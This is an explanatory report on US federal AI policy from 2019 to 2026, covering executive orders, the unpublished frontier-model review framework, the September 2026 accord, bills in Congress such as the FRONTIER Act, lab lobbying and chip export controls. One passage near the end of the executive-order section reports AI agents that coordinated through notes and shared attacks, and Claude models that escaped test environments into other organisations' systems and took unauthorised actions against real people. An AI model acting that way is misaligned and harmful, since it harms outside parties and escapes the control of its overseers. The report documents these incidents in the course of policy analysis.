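# United States federal AI policy, the frontier labs and the US position abroad

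## Presidential AI policy from 2019 to 2026

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence. Since 2019 presidents have made AI policy mainly through executive orders, policy plans and agreements with companies, while Congress has debated bills and states have passed their own laws. Donald Trump signed the first presidential order on AI in February 2019. Joe Biden signed a far longer one in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Trump's second administration began by removing rules. It partly changed course in 2026, when officials began examining the most powerful new models before release, with the developers' consent.

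Those models are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them are frontier labs. The five most relevant here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, often takes part in the same policy discussions.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a presidential directive that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Each order must rest on the Constitution or on a law Congress has passed. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it struck down Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills.

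A president can therefore tell agencies what to study, what to buy, which crimes to prosecute first and how to use powers that Congress has given them, but cannot appropriate money, create a crime, or place a duty on a private company that no statute supports. The next president can revoke these instructions with a signature. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the standard limits in its closing clauses, which make every instruction subject to existing law and available funds and give nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

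Most of the work falls to a few agencies.

| Body | Where it sits | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department | Writes technical standards; has no regulatory power |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST | Tests frontier models; the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Runs export controls, including those on chips |
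| National Security Agency (NSA) | Pentagon | Signals intelligence; its director decides which models need special review |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | White House | Sets rules for agencies' own spending and technology |
| Federal Trade Commission | Independent commission | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices |

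### First steps, 2019 to 2023

Trump's Executive Order 13859 of February 11, 2019 focused on research and competitiveness. He told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open federal data and computing power to researchers, and train workers. He also asked NIST for a plan on technical standards. The order provided no new funding and imposed no requirements on companies.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, reported in March 2021 that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. In October 2022 Biden's science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. It set out five principles, including protection from discriminatory algorithms and the option of a human alternative. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 gave organisations a voluntary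 method for handling AI risks under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage).

In July 2023, at the White House's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to test their systems before release, with outside experts taking part, and to protect the files that hold a trained model. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the pledge. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September.

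### Biden's order and the 10^26 threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, was the first to put a legal duty on the frontier labs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industrial production for national defence. The relevant power was the act's authority to collect information about the country's industrial base.

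Biden instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and worked across many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping to make biological weapons or powerful automated hacking.

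Because nobody could measure all of that in advance, the order set an interim test based on computation. A company had to report a model if its training run, the computation through which a model learns from data, used more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had crossed the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order.

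The reports had to cover current and planned training, the security of the model's files, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its dangerous behaviour. Commerce gained no power to stop a training run or a release, but Republican critics still considered the order an abuse of a law about wartime production. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finalise it.

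In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that would test AI models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The agreements could outlast the order because they were voluntary and did not depend on the Defense Production Act.

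### What ended in January 2025 and what replaced it

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duty and the use of the 10^26 threshold as a federal trigger. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He ordered officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with that policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

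In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and narrowed its work to assessing foreign models and running voluntary tests for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. CAISI also continued the institute's testing relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic.

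The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with more than 90 proposed federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen US leadership abroad. It was largely a programme of deregulation and construction. It called for quicker permits for data centres, support for models that anyone can download, and a revised NIST framework without references to misinformation, diversity or climate change. But it also gave CAISI the task of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, so government testing remained part of the programme. For federal agencies' own use of AI, OMB issued new rules in April 2025 that kept safeguards for high-impact uses, and a July order barred models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as ideological biases or social agendas. In December,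 the president issued an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration turned its attention back to frontier models because of the risk of hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the House Republican Policy Committee's one-page briefing on the June order, explains that these models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex cyber operations with little human input.

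Most of Executive Order 14409 accordingly concerns defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to put the protection of military and civilian networks first, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. He also told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The part on frontier models is short, and officials had 60 days to carry it out. It works in this order:

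1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials run classified benchmarks of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
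4. Developer and government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Only cyber capability counts towards the designation, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help with biological weapons would not qualify. The 30-day period ends with release to trusted partners, which may come before public release. The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. It expressly states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

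Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable changes. The signed order shortened the government's access period from up to 90 days to 30, and it added the secretary of commerce to the consultations. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) rightly leads with the shorter access period, though 30 days is still more than twice the 14 that some in the industry had wanted.

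### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework roughly on schedule. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House and agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it.

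*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gathers the main reports about the framework, which come from people who were in the room or close to it. The framework applies to closed-source models that show "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term has a clear definition. Under the framework, companies should hand over models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, a model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees face limits on using it. If the reports are right, those limits would apply to internal deployment (a company's use of its own unreleased models), which many earlier governance proposals overlooked.

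Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. As Nolan points out, this excludes the Chinese releases that worry US officials most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary arrangement with American companies would hardly have covered them anyway. The gap also matters for American models, because a company cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Advance testing is therefore more important for these models than for those their makers can switch off. Some smaller developers also worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

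Critics with otherwise differing views objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described the framework as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, not the national security apparatus. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unreleased. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*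 reported that the White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents anyway.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks classified, since publishing the hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. It is much less clear why the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the method for choosing trusted partners should be secret.

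By early October officials had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Meta and xAI are not on that list. Curi reports that the Commerce Department manages the process, whereas Nolan's August account described a mix of officials in charge and no single agency. The process may simply have developed in the two months between the accounts. Either way, Commerce has a larger part in the process than the June order provided for, since the order gave it a consulting role and did not mention CAISI.

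CAISI's position is less secure than that suggests. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The request matters more than the new name, because outsiders will trust the center's findings less if they suspect that the president's staff see them first and can shape them.

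### The accord of September 29 and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order does not change any company's obligations.

On the same day Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

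1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
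4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that repairs happen.

No layer includes a government body. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no legal duty. Of the six companies, all but xAI had already signed the 2023 pledges. The accord adds a chain of responsibility that ends with named directors.

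The signatories and the president's advisers read it differently, as Basu (2026) points out in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to do its work, or until about early February 2027 if the count began with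 the announcement.

Its members and patrons disagree on the goal. Curi describes Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as quiet supporters of some oversight, while Michael and Sacks fear that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor, who co-chairs the group, has suggested that it may divide AI regulation among existing agencies.

### Does voluntary review work if nobody can stop a release?

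Kupor makes the administration's best argument. Policymakers who assume "a static set of knowledge", he told Curi, will write regulations with unintended consequences, and in such a fast-moving field a rigid law could be obsolete almost immediately. Biden's threshold gives his argument some support, because it counted operations, which measures how much computation went into a model but doesn't directly measure what the model can do. The NSA's benchmarks test the ability that worries officials, and the NSA can revise them without a new order.

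Opponents of voluntary review can accept that AI changes too quickly for fixed thresholds, but that speed doesn't explain why a developer should be free to skip the test. Biden's order already required Commerce to update its thresholds. A law could likewise let an agency revise its tests every month and hold back any model that fails them.

The day after the June order, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, welcomed it as a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk" (remarks carried by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, 2026). The order does not give the government that power. A lab can decline to submit a model, or submit it and release it on schedule even if the findings are bad. Officials could object and warn the trusted partners, but Congress has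 given no agency a general power to do more.

Persuasion may still have a large effect. Companies that want good relations with Washington have reasons to cooperate, and three leading labs have done so. Thierer objects to this pressure because it works like a licence but lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. Both critics can be right, because an informal system can put heavy pressure on companies that want to stay in favour while having no effect on a company willing to lose that favour.

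Officials also place hope in private liability. Kupor and others believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards carry consequences under securities law that rival government oversight. This is plausible, because directors who have received a written warning will struggle to tell investors that they knew of no problem. But securities law protects investors rather than others who are harmed, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers, and it usually applies after the damage is done.

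Several of the worst failures of 2026 came before any release, which is a problem for both camps. Nolan recounts that OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and later shared partial attacks. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. The British government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during its own cyber evaluations, for which it had allowed internet access and switched off key safeguards. A power to block releases would have prevented none of this. The accord's first layer covers conduct during training, so it reaches further than the June order on this point, but the companies'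 own staff, auditors and boards are responsible for enforcing it.

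## Bills in Congress, the frontier labs and the advocacy groups

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Members have discussed one since at least May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable systems. Narrower bills have advanced further. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a related bill, passed by the Senate in January 2026, that would let victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries sue. Otherwise, the federal government relies on older laws, such as those on consumer protection. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations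 of those laws, CBS News reported.

McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development than before, but warned that they might not do so quickly. One reason is that members who agree on safety rules for the labs still disagree about what should happen to existing state rules.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI regulation. The bill would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

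Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, and in November they were circulating new language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The annual defense bill was one possible vehicle, but negotiators left preemption out of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Unveil Defense Bill Without Spectrum Veto Language, AI Moratorium* (2025). Trump then promised a "ONE RULE" executive order, arguing that no company could be expected to get 50 approvals each time it wanted to do something.

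Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It instructed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, acknowledging that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. A state AI law remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

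In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal safety duties for large developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Under their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, states could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would preempt. Her office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

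The sponsors argue that a developer trains a model once and releases it across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for all the others. Differences between states also cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, for example, while New York gives them 72 hours. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill that followed, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

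Opponents reply that state laws are the only binding rules in the country written for frontier models. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a regulatory floor into a ceiling, and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Some conservatives also opposed preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy of Texas calling it a "non-starter".

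The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation in general. Three states have enacted frontier safety laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A lab that complies with one already meets much of what the others require. The better argument for a federal law is that the federal government can do things states cannot do well, such as testing models against classified intelligence. That is a reason to add federal powers, but it does not by itself require taking any away from the states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) similarly judged the June draft to be the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping.

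### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Obernolte and Trahan accepted some of this criticism. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a shorter bill with narrower preemption. It groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
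| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, which state attorneys general could sue to collect.

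The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses the 10^26 threshold from Biden's revoked order. Unlike the order, it counts the computation spent on modifying a model later as well as on its original training, and it lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The ban on lowering it is a serious weakness. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the law will not cover those models unless Congress passes another act.

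The licensed verifiers are private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license them after checking that they are independent of the industry and that their methods are adequate. The verifiers could access a company's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce.

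The standard that verifiers would apply is less demanding than it sounds. The bill treats risk mitigation as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could pass a quite dangerous model by taking a generous view of its benefits. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. This protection makes some sense, since few firms would inspect frontier models if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work, so a lot would depend on how willing the under secretary was to revoke one.

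The secretary of commerce could also stop a model. The process would run as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, and it has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
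3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed on a fresh finding.
4. Only then can the developer challenge the merits in court, before the federal district court in Washington, DC.

A company could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse and never issued a final one, no judge would look at the evidence except on a constitutional claim. However, the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over 45 days, which the biggest labs might be able to afford. The ten-year prison term for willful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

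This power covers development and internal use, so it partly addresses the problem of models that escape their test environments before release. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to one such escape when the bill came out. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models. A developer would probably have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face as a loss of control, but officials could issue an emergency order only if they foresaw harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so he had good reason to want such rules.

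Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The clause would make it harder for the White House to hold back a release through informal pressure, which free-market critics of the voluntary review complain about. It would also remove an option officials might want if the formal process proved too slow.

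The July bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on the use of AI, the protection of minors and their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The ban is narrower than the one in June, but it drops the three-year limit, so it would last until Congress repealed it.

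The changes won over some sceptics. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and its audits. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. The bill gives employees a confidential channel for reporting incidents but does not stop their employer from firing them for using it. Adding that protection would be easy and worthwhile, because many important incidents are visible only to a company's staff.

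The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Subramanyam had wanted a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, in September, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by then. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Rival proposals

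The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a competing bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. It has much in common with the FRONTIER Act, including safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but differs greatly in how it treats the states. In a release from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her own state to set safeguards.

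In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating privately. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of their draft, based on two aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models. The negotiators had not settled who would test the models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

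Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | State law |
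|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Secretary of commerce, by temporary order; courts review later | Displaces state rules for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers | Government, under a targeted emergency power | States may go further |
| Senate draft (September) | In dispute | Government; the company can challenge the decision in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
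| Anthropic's bill (October) | Evaluators who need no licence | Government, if it first shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The most important choice is between private and government testers. Private firms can pay more and hire faster than a federal agency, but a verifier that depends on a handful of large customers has a reason not to upset them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first because no independent private market exists yet, and that it could hand the work to approved firms as a market develops. Starting with government testers is the more cautious course. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors partly concede the point, since their bill requires a yearly study of whether verifiers are numerous and independent enough. But a government tester would need far more staff and money than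 CAISI has had, and firmer independence from the White House.

The proposals also differ in what could go wrong during a delay. Anthropic's bill could leave a dangerous model in use while government lawyers made their case to a judge, whereas the FRONTIER Act could keep a safe model out of use for weeks because an official had made a mistake. If the harm is really catastrophic, losing the use of a safe model is the smaller loss, provided that the orders are short and the official has to justify them.

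Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject the idea that testing can make the most advanced AI systems safe enough to build. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill's definitions are too broad. This criticism is fair, because a ban on precursors has to describe a system that nobody has built in terms of systems that people already use. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, which is to ban recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI).

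### What the labs ask for and what they spend

The labs all say they want federal rules, but they disagree on what those rules should be. In its March 2025 submission for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government. OpenAI published a fuller blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, in the same week as the Obernolte-Trahan draft and Altman's meetings with congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In 2025, Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Meta put more weight on the freedom to release open-weight models and the right to train on public data.

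Anthropic took a different position on state regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, and the company endorsed California's frontier safety law that September. But its own bill of October 2026 would have overridden some state laws, so its position on preemption is now closer to that of its rivals.

The companies and their executives also fund super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single national framework and opposes candidates who favour strict state rules. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own committees for state races and put $20 million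 into one in California. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson of ARI helps to lead the group, so ARI and Anthropic may not be fully independent of each other when they take the same side.

These are large sums by the standards of AI lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, so Anthropic's one donation was nearly 28 times its lobbying spending for that year. The effect of the money is harder to judge, because candidates win for many reasons and a well-funded committee can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Legislation is a better measure. By early December 2026, the industry's biggest committee had still not achieved its main goal, which was for Congress to displace the state laws.

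### Advocacy groups and public opinion

Encode began in 2020, when Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old in California, organised students against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. It has since become one of the more effective small groups in state politics. It co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and its successor SB 53, which he signed in 2025. It also backed New York's RAISE Act. Encode has a direct stake in the preemption fight because the FRONTIER Act would displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the two laws it helped to pass.

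Its dispute with OpenAI began in December 2024, when Encode asked to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company. OpenAI subpoenaed the group the following year, and a sheriff's deputy delivered a demand for documents to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said the demand covered private messages about SB 53 and accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding the groups that opposed it. Encode denied that he was funding it. A company in litigation can reasonably ask who is funding the other side's allies, but messages about a state safety bill have little to do with that, and legal fees alone can deter a group with a few employees.

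PauseAI US calls for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. Holly Elmore leads the group, which protests outside the labs' offices and organises volunteers to call and meet their members of Congress. The demand for a treaty answers the usual objection that an American pause would hand the lead to China, but it also makes the group's goal depend on China's consent and on some way to check that nobody is training in secret. No bill in Congress would deliver what the group wants. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest, but an act of Congress could not bind Chinese developers working in China.

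Two other groups use methods that fall between those of Encode and PauseAI US. ARI focuses mainly on Congress and wants any federal standards to leave state laws in place. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. It also organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

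Most Americans favour AI safety rules, at least in general terms. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. That margin could explain why even the labs present themselves as supporters of regulation. The question did not mention states, licences or emergency orders, so a member of Congress could cite the result in support of nearly every bill described here.

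### The next Congress

Control of Congress changes in January 2027, after the Democratic gains that Smith (2026) examines in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced under a new number, and the SAFE AI Act may be introduced for the first time in the new Congress. New committee chairs will decide which of them gets a markup. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a Democratic bill that preserved every state law would need his consent or many Republican votes.

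## Chip export controls, talks with China and the AI summits

The federal government has far more power to restrict exports than to regulate frontier models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can bar companies from exporting sensitive technology, and willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Since October 2022 the department has used this power to limit China's supply of the chips that developers need to train and run frontier models. On the domestic side of this policy, the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise American chip factories, and Stargate, a private venture that Trump announced in January 2025, plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

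### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets a technical threshold above which a company needs an export licence to sell a chip. Whether the bureau grants one depends mostly on where the chip is going and who will own it. Officials judge applications case by case for some destinations and start from a presumption of denial for others. The controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips largely in Taiwan, but it uses American technology, and the "foreign direct product" rules extend US licensing to goods made that way.

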